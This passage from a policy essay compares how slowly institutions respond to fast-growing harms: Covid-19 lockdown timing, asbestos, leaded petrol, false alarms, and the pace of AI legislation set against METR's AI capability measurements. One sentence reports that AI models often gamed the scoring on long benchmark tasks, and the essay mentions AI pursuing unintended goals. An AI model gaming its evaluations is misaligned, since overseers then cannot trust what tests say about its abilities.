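The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term *policy drift* for cases where a rule stays the same but its effects change because the world around it has changed. He argues in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) that most American social programmes survived attempts to cut them after the 1970s, but protected families from less and less of the risk they faced. In *Layering and Drift*, Farrell (2005) links this to the many points at which American politicians can block a large change. Such obstacles protect a programme from abolition but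 also make it hard to update.

Some governments decide which AI models need extra safeguards based on the computing power used to train them. But developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If the threshold stays the same, increasingly capable models could therefore fall below it.

### Delay that only looks like inertia

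Suppose the fraud bill sits in a committee for a year. The reason may be inertia, with the members following their usual timetable even though the fraud is growing much faster than the problems that timetable was meant for.

A committee may delay a bill on payment holds because it is waiting for a trial that compares two kinds of hold. In that case, its members should be able to say what they hope to learn and when they will decide. Or the banks may have persuaded the chair to keep the bill off the agenda, which is obstruction. Or everyone may want to act, but the ministry has only two people who understand voice-cloning software and both are busy. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical skill to engage with AI research.

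These causes often occur together, and most of the evidence for the theories does not distinguish between them. Republicans had a substantive argument against expanding Social Security during the war, so real disagreement was partly responsible for the lost decade. Olson and Tsebelis explain successful obstruction at least as well as inertia. Premise 3 requires only that institutions respond late, but the cause matters to anyone who wants a faster response, because hiring engineers won't help if a lobby is blocking the law.

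### How these delays apply to AI

Bengio and colleagues describe several features of AI that could lengthen the lag. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. A small number of models support services in health care, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can cause harm in many places at once, and no single regulator sees all of it. Companies often release a model outside the country where they built it. Outside scientists can't easily check the companies' work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the most capable models may be available only inside the companies.

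These are good reasons to expect long delays, but they don't measure any. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, suggests how one might do so for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Liu divides the delay into three parts:

- *Observational lag* is the time until the use of the machines and its effects on work become reliably visible.
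- *Institutional lag* is the time from a verified sign of a problem to a substantive response.
- *Distributive lag* is the time until support reaches the workers or regions that need it.

Observational lag can be long even when governments collect a lot of data. If robots take over the carrying in a warehouse and people still pick and pack, everyone keeps their job and the employment figures don't change, although hours or pay may fall. Statistics for 2024 count 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide, but they don't record which tasks the robots took over. Liu therefore also wants to know what share of robots the reports cover. A regulator can answer every report within a month and still be far behind if nine in ten robots are never reported.

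Liu counts opening a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, but not speeches or early consultations. In the fraud example, the institutional lag could therefore end years before losses fell.

Liu gives no measurements of these lags, and accepts that robots running general AI models are mostly still in research, trials or early commercial use. The paper therefore offers a way to test premise 3 for robots, but no evidence for it yet. Liu argues that slow institutions make other harms worse because nobody detects or limits those harms early. Despite its title, the paper doesn't claim that late governance will always do more direct harm than job losses.

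### Are states really chasing technology?

In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm say they think it is misleading to describe governments as struggling to catch up with technology, a story the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the *law-lag narrative*. Governments have published strategies to promote AI since at least 2017, and some have given AI companies tax breaks. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. The European Union's proposed AI Act was partly meant to encourage the use of AI, and it at first left out general-purpose systems, in part because large technology companies lobbied for this. Doezema and Frahm worry that talk of lag hides these choices, so the public never gets to debate whether governments should promote AI at all.

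Governments have not been passive, and those with national AI strategies had clearly noticed AI. Some of the delay was deliberate. President Obama argued in 2016 that regulation should stay minimal while the technology was young. In 2019 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch accused companies of prolonging debates about ethics to postpone laws.

This objection doesn't refute premise 3, because a government can fund a technology quickly and still be slow to protect people from it. The government in the fraud example might have given the voice-copying company a research grant years before it passed the fraud law. Governments also control less of AI's development than the objection implies. The $140 million for the institutes is less than a thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have announced for data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues. And paying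 for research doesn't let a government predict the results or how people will misuse them.

Public funding for AI adoption may even make institutions respond later. Every hospital or school that a government pays to adopt an AI system will train its staff and organize its work around that system, so changing the rules later will cost more.

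## What has late action cost where the cost can be estimated?

In the invented fraud case, a parliament that decided twice as fast would have cut the lag only from 54 months to 45. Whether those nine months matter depends on how fast the fraud grows. If the fraud doubled every year, it would be about 40% smaller at month 45 than at month 54.

Suppose a problem doubles in size every *D* days. If the response comes *L* days late, the problem is

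2^(*L*/*D*)

times as large when the response arrives. For an epidemic that doubles every three days, a week's delay gives 2^(7/3), or about five times as many infections.

| Delay | Doubles every 3 days | Doubles every 7 days | Doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 weeks | 25 times | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 weeks | 128 times | 8 times | 1.6 times |

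A given delay multiplies an exponentially growing problem by the same factor however small the problem is at the start, so responding takes the fewest resources when the problem is hardest to see. An outbreak of 100 infections that doubles every three days reaches 6,400 after eighteen days and 12,800 after twenty-one. Someone who waits for the numbers to look alarming has only a few days to act before thousands more people are infected.

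The formula assumes steady growth and a response that works equally well on an outbreak of any size. Real epidemics slow down as people become cautious or immune, so the formula is useful only for the early weeks.

### Britain in early 2020

The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 published its Module 2 report, on government decisions, in November 2025. The inquiry heard oral evidence from 166 witnesses (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late".

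Hallett believes there were warning signs in January, once scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing far more serious illness there than Chinese officials reported. In her statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she calls February "a lost month". All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They also learned that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March.

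The first death in England came on 5 March. A week later the government told people with a new cough or fever to stay at home. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and asked whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. It ordered a full lockdown on 23 March, about two months after the first credible warnings.

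The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* attributes the delay partly to a shortage of tests, which hid how far the virus had spread, and to misleading assurances from the health department that Britain was well prepared. Scientists also underestimated the speed of the epidemic, and the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that they at first advised holding back restrictions until nearer the peak, partly so that immunity could build up. Containment had failed by 12 March, but Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* reports that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on it. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, says the experts "advised us to do almost nothing" and accuses the inquiry of rewriting history. Even if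 ministers had followed scientific advice exactly in early March, they would probably not have locked down much sooner.

Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that many people in government were "really not getting what exponential growth was actually going to mean".

By the autumn, the UK had far more tests and better data, and scientists had predicted a second wave for months, so poor information can't explain the delays that followed. England did not lock down again until 5 November. The inquiry thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October could have made the November one shorter or even unnecessary. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed tighter restrictions, but did not begin its two-week lockdown until 23 October. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, and its cases grew more slowly. Hallett calls the repetition of the spring's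 mistakes inexcusable.

### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

The inquiry's best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a fall of 48%. This estimate relies on modelling from Imperial College London. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) built a model that divided the population of each English region into people who could still catch the virus, were infected or had recovered, with separate groups for care homes and hospital patients. They adjusted the model until it matched records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then changed the lockdown date and ran it again.

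| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March (actual) | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In this model, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, and locking down a week later would have caused about 84,000 more. The lockdown's start date mattered far more than its end date. Lifting it two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December.

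A week's delay multiplies deaths by 1.9 or 2.7 here, well short of the factor of five that the simple formula gives for a three-day doubling time. People had probably started to keep their distance before 23 March, which slowed the epidemic. The lockdown also did not stop all of the growth at once, because the virus kept spreading inside care homes, which accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths by August.

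A separate model comes closer to the formula. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* finds that acting a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by 34,000 by 1 June, and that acting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93%. Those percentages imply that cases grew almost fourfold each week. This model moves both the voluntary measures and the lockdown earlier, which may partly explain its larger effect.

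*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of lockdowns, object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the presentation, because the inquiry's summary gives the 23,000 without a range, although the table's range implies anything from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. That range covers only the uncertainty inside the model. People might have obeyed the order less if it had come a week earlier, when fewer had died and fewer were frightened, and nobody can observe what they would have done.

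However, in two models built in different ways, the week's delay in locking down led to tens of thousands of additional deaths because infections multiplied in the meantime. The delay could have made little difference only if the lockdown did little to reduce infections, or if people would have cut their contacts just as much, and just as early, without it.

The figure also covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity and could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures had also come earlier. The BBC points out that the inquiry does not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's total pandemic toll of 227,000 deaths. Some of the 23,000 might therefore have died later. But infection was less dangerous later. Knock and colleagues estimate that the chance of an infected person dying fell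 from 1.0% to about 0.8% during the first wave, and vaccination began in December.

Delay also does little harm when a problem is not growing fast. In *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, earlier lockdowns substantially reduced hospital admissions in most scenarios, but starting the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect. People were already reducing their contacts before it began.

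### Could milder steps have been enough?

Hallett's inquiry found that if the government had introduced the advice of 16 March sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter, and might conceivably have been unnecessary. If that is right, people lost freedom and schooling, as well as lives, because of the delay. In the model where all the measures start a week earlier, full lockdown lasts 35 days instead of 69, which supports the finding that it might have been shorter.

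It is more doubtful that milder measures could have avoided a lockdown. Knock and colleagues found that in England in 2020, only national lockdowns consistently reduced the average number of people each infected person infected to below one. Milder measures slowed the epidemic's growth without reversing it. Slower growth would still have helped. If the measures had stretched the doubling time from three days to seven, infections would have grown eightfold in three weeks instead of 128-fold, and the government could have used the time to see whether the measures were working and to plan for a lockdown. None of the UK's four governments had a plan for imposing a lockdown or a strategy for ending one.

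### Asbestos and lead

Covid-19 gave governments weeks to respond. With asbestos and leaded petrol they had decades, and the response was still late.

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that its dust was harming workers. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers it covered, and Britain introduced dust controls for part of the industry. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory were about ten times as likely as other men to die of lung cancer. Their employer, Turner & Newall, tried to stop Doll from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who had only lived near the mines.

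Manufacturers then argued that workers could handle asbestos safely under proper controls. Canada, a major exporter, challenged a French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. In 1999, a century after Deane's warning, Britain banned the last type still in use.

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's case studies on ignored warnings puts the number of deaths from mesothelioma in the hundreds of thousands, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Only part of that total is due to delay, because some people would have died even if governments had acted on the first good evidence about asbestos. A Dutch study from the 1990s estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims compared with the ban it introduced in 1993, or roughly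 1,200 for each year of delay.

Delay in acting on asbestos was harmful because mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, usually takes 20 to 50 years to appear. Suppose each year's use of a material eventually kills 1,000 people, who die 35 years later. A government that bans the material on the day of the first death will still see another 35,000 deaths. In Britain, about 5,000 people a year still die of asbestos-related diseases, and a great deal of asbestos remains in buildings.

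Oil and car companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Experts warned of the danger to health at a one-day American hearing in 1925, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). An alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts judged it cleaner, but the industry chose lead and the rest of the world followed.

For decades, nearly all the research on lead came from the industry or from scientists it paid, who described the lead in people's bodies as normal. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. By then cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. Governments began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the amount of lead in children's blood quickly fell.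 Nearly every country had stopped using leaded petrol by 2012.

Lead's main harm is hard to count because it is spread thinly over so many people. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children. They put the average loss across the whole population at about 2.6 IQ points. Only large studies could detect this loss, because a doctor could not have found it by examining one child. For forty years, hardly anyone outside the industry carried out such studies.

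The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the agency's first volume, which suggests that a lack of political will mattered more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. The two are hard to separate in the case of lead, because the companies that opposed a ban also paid for most of the research. Mercury poisoning in the Japanese town of Minamata is a clearer case. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and traced it to waste from a chemical factory, but the government neither stopped the pollution nor banned people from eating the contaminated fish. It accepted that mercury was the cause only after the factory abandoned the polluting process in 1968.

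### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected these stories because the warnings had been correct, so they make early action look obviously right. An editorial team and its advisers chose the cases, and the agency asked people with long involvement in each one to write it up. Such a collection can show how delay happens, but not how often.

Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, 100 of them correct, and respond late to 30 of the correct ones. Case studies of those 30 would fill two volumes. Someone who read only those volumes might conclude that officials should act on every warning, which would mean restricting 900 harmless things. A fair test would also include the false alarms and the warnings that governments heeded fairly promptly, as they did with the ozone layer.

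When the agency prepared the first volume, it invited industry to suggest false alarms, but no suitable example emerged. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

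| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified crops |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

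Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced is too strong, because their result depends on where the burden of proof lies. They count a case as a false alarm only if there is good evidence of safety. Genetically modified crops are in their unsettled group, for example, although the US National Academies found no evidence in 2016 that eating the approved ones is riskier than eating ordinary crops. Leaving aside the cases that failed for other reasons, false alarms make up 6% of the remaining 64 if every unsettled risk turns out to be real, and 56% if none does.

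Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the idea of counting cases but objects that the criteria in an earlier version of the study can label a risk "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm. He argues that the study sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

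The definition also excludes much of what worries critics of regulation. It doesn't count a rule that is far too strict for a small but real risk, or a scare that does harm without any rule. After the MMR scare, for example, British parents had fewer children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Like the agency's own stories, the 88 cases are not a random sample, since most come from four works that set out to collect scares. The study is good evidence that many famous "false alarms" were mislabeled, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings are false.

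The swine flu case is the one of the four genuine false alarms that most resembles the situation in 2020. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disease, and by mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost a little over $200 million.

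Ford may still have been right to act on what he knew. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. In economic terms alone, a programme that could prevent half of such a loss would be worth $220 million if the chance of a pandemic were above about 11%. The better criticism is that the experts hardly discussed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, as one member of the advisory committee suggested. Some of the others reasonably worried that it would take too long to distribute, but the committee never openly weighed that risk against the risk of injecting 200 million people too soon.

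The swine flu false alarm ended within a year, which fits Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that governments can correct false alarms quickly. But the false alarm over food irradiation, a way of killing bacteria in food, took much longer to correct. American regulators gave no new approvals for irradiation from the late 1960s until the 1980s.

### Which of these would AI resemble?

Some harms from AI could spread like an epidemic. A method of fraud or hacking that AI agents can carry out is easy to copy, and a criminal who has it can run a thousand agents as easily as ten. The damage done by a late response would depend on how quickly the harm doubles, which nobody has measured for any serious harm from AI. A two-year delay would make the problem sixteen times as large if it doubled every six months, but only 1.4 times as large if it doubled every four years.

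Other harms from AI would build up more like those from asbestos, which stays in the walls after a ban. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. If testers later find that the model helps people make weapons, any rule passed in response will apply only to later models. The history of lead shows the danger of relying on an industry's own research, and outside scientists already struggle to check what AI companies report about their systems.

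In each of the historical cases, people knew of a measure that would work, such as staying at home, using a different additive or insulating buildings with something else. The estimates of the harm from delay all depend on this. Banks can likewise respond to AI fraud by holding a payment for a day. But no one yet has a proven remedy for an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so acting a year earlier might mean another year of research or a year of rules that don't work.

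The past cases also don't show how likely the gravest warnings about AI are to be true. Doll could count deaths among factory workers, but people have not lost control of AI, so there are no resulting harms to count. For AI harms that have already begun, the damage done by acting late could in principle be estimated. Knock and colleagues could estimate the effect of a one-week delay because hospitals had recorded admissions and deaths every day since the epidemic began, but few governments keep a comparable record of AI-enabled fraud.

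## How far behind AI are the institutions that govern it?

Researchers have measured how fast AI systems improve, and public records show how long governments take to pass laws about them. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much AI changes in the time it takes to pass a law. The comparison doesn't cover how fast AI's harms grow, which nobody has measured.

### The length of task that AI can do

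METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gives software tasks to skilled people and to AI agents. It times the people and records how often the agents succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, on which the model should succeed half the time. If *H* is the horizon and a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

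1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These times are for people new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

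Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Progress has since sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR estimated one doubling every 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

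The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

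Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert, METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, often because the model had gamed the scoring. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

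A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at about five minutes, so some of the growth that followed came from this easier range. Beyond that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, which makes the recent doublings harder to dismiss.

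METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier for developers to train models on similar tasks. Models' judgment seems to improve more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its researchers found none of the designs useful.

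*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap has been widening. The 129-day figure therefore probably overstates how quickly AI becomes useful in ordinary work.

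### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Governments could plan around a steady doubling time, but planning would be much harder under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces more capable systems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for signs of this at the company that makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

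Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

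Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the same researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this might soon change.

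Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It also argues that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. A regulator who relied on that report would have learned of the problem about three months late, and only because Anthropic had given METR access.

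Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a stricter question: would AI progress keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power? They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it happens only if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

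Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation sets the return to research at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and puts the last term at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

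Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If the earlier model made no difference to their work, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. To reach 15% over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the factor of four is very likely an overestimate, so by this calculation AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

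The 9% is an average, though, and they expect the gain per point has been rising. Suppose the first ten points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. The gain per point would be about 4% over the first ten points and 18% over the last six. The average would still be 9%, but the latest models would be past the threshold.

These results don't contradict METR's. Companies are still adding staff and computing power, so progress can double in speed even if it couldn't accelerate without those additions. Shortages of computing power or data, or politics, could also slow it. Town councils may so far have done more to slow AI than Congress has. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that ended in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

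### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depend on how risky a use of AI is. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Parliament and member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal. The EU published the law in July 2024 and changed its dates in 2026 through amendments known as the *digital omnibus*.

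| Date | What happens | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the law | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses apply, such as social scoring | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce those duties, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 (first planned for August 2026) | Rules apply to most stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring | 79 |
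| 2 August 2028 (first planned for August 2027) | Rules apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 87 |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists the new dates for high-risk systems, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) includes the date for enforcement against developers.

The EU has dealt with frontier AI faster than the last row suggests. The chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition to the AI Act, but its duties were among the first to apply. The AI Office could not enforce them for another year, however.

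The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the Parliament adopted it the following June. The EU took about seven months to postpone rules that it had spent more than three years writing. The omnibus also restricts the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If that is right, the same argument will return before December 2027.

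### The United States

The US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them within its two-year term, and AI bills have repeatedly lapsed. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of automated decisions, first appeared in 2019, and its sponsors have reintroduced it three times. In December 2024, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a federal office that would review the most capable models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, but it lapsed about two weeks later.

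Legislation moved faster in 2026. On 23 July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. They based it on a larger bill, whose discussion draft had appeared only seven weeks earlier. In those weeks the drafters cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, closed a gap that would have exempted a rich developer with no revenue, and gave the commerce secretary the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill provided no money for the office that would administer it.

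Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three is law, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

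States have been quicker. In February 2024 a California state senator introduced a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

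Presidents can act even faster. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration at first preferred to leave AI companies alone, but Cunningham and colleagues note that it reacted to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Like Biden's order, the executive order of June 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not go through Congress. Such measures are quick to adopt for that reason, but a later president can also easily abandon them.

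### Agreements between countries

Rival governments can sometimes agree quickly on a narrow measure. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals within ten months. A US-China hotline for AI incidents is a similarly narrow measure, because the two governments can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on what AI systems should be allowed to do.

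Limits on weapons take much longer. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

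### How many doublings fit into one law?

The EU took 1,178 days to get from the proposal for the AI Act to the published law. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, that is

1,178 / 129 ≈ 9.1 doublings

and 2^9.1 is about 560. Suppose a government proposes a law today, takes as long as the EU did, and the trend holds. A model that can now do one working day's task would have a successor that could do a task of more than two working years. METR's range for the doubling time makes the answer anything from about eight months to ten years, before counting the other doubts about long tasks.

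Much of the Act's passage took place when progress was slower. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have doubled 5.5 times during that passage, growing by a factor of about 46. The table applies both rates to other cases.

| Step | Time taken | Doublings at one per 7 months | Doublings at one per 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: discussion draft to introduced bill | 7 weeks | 0.2 | 0.4 |
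| EU omnibus: postponement of the main high-risk rules | 16 months | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| California: first bill to a law in force | 23 months | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| EU AI Act: proposal to published law | 39 months | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| EU AI Act: proposal to the main high-risk rules | 79 months | 11.3 | 18.7 |

Obernolte and Trahan drafted their bill in an impressive seven weeks, but another full doubling has passed since they introduced it.

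Laws don't go out of date at the same rate as models improve. A duty to publish a safety plan makes as much sense for a model that can complete a month-long task as for one that can complete an hour-long one. The training-compute thresholds in California's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act go out of date faster, because capable models can fall below them.

The EU's slowness also had an accidental benefit. If the EU had finished the AI Act in eighteen months, the law would have come out before ChatGPT and would probably have had no chapter on general-purpose models.

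### Why capability is not the same as harm

A model that can do longer tasks causes harm only when someone misuses it or it does something its users didn't intend, and many organisations are slow to use AI for anything important. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption limits some harms, such as mass unemployment or dependence on systems that nobody can replace.

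Criminals may move faster, partly because they can tolerate failure. With *β* set to 1 in the formula for success, as an illustration, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 20% of the time at a hacking task that would take an expert 40 hours. Someone who tried the same task on ten similar companies would have an 89% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

| Model's time horizon | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
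|---|---|---|
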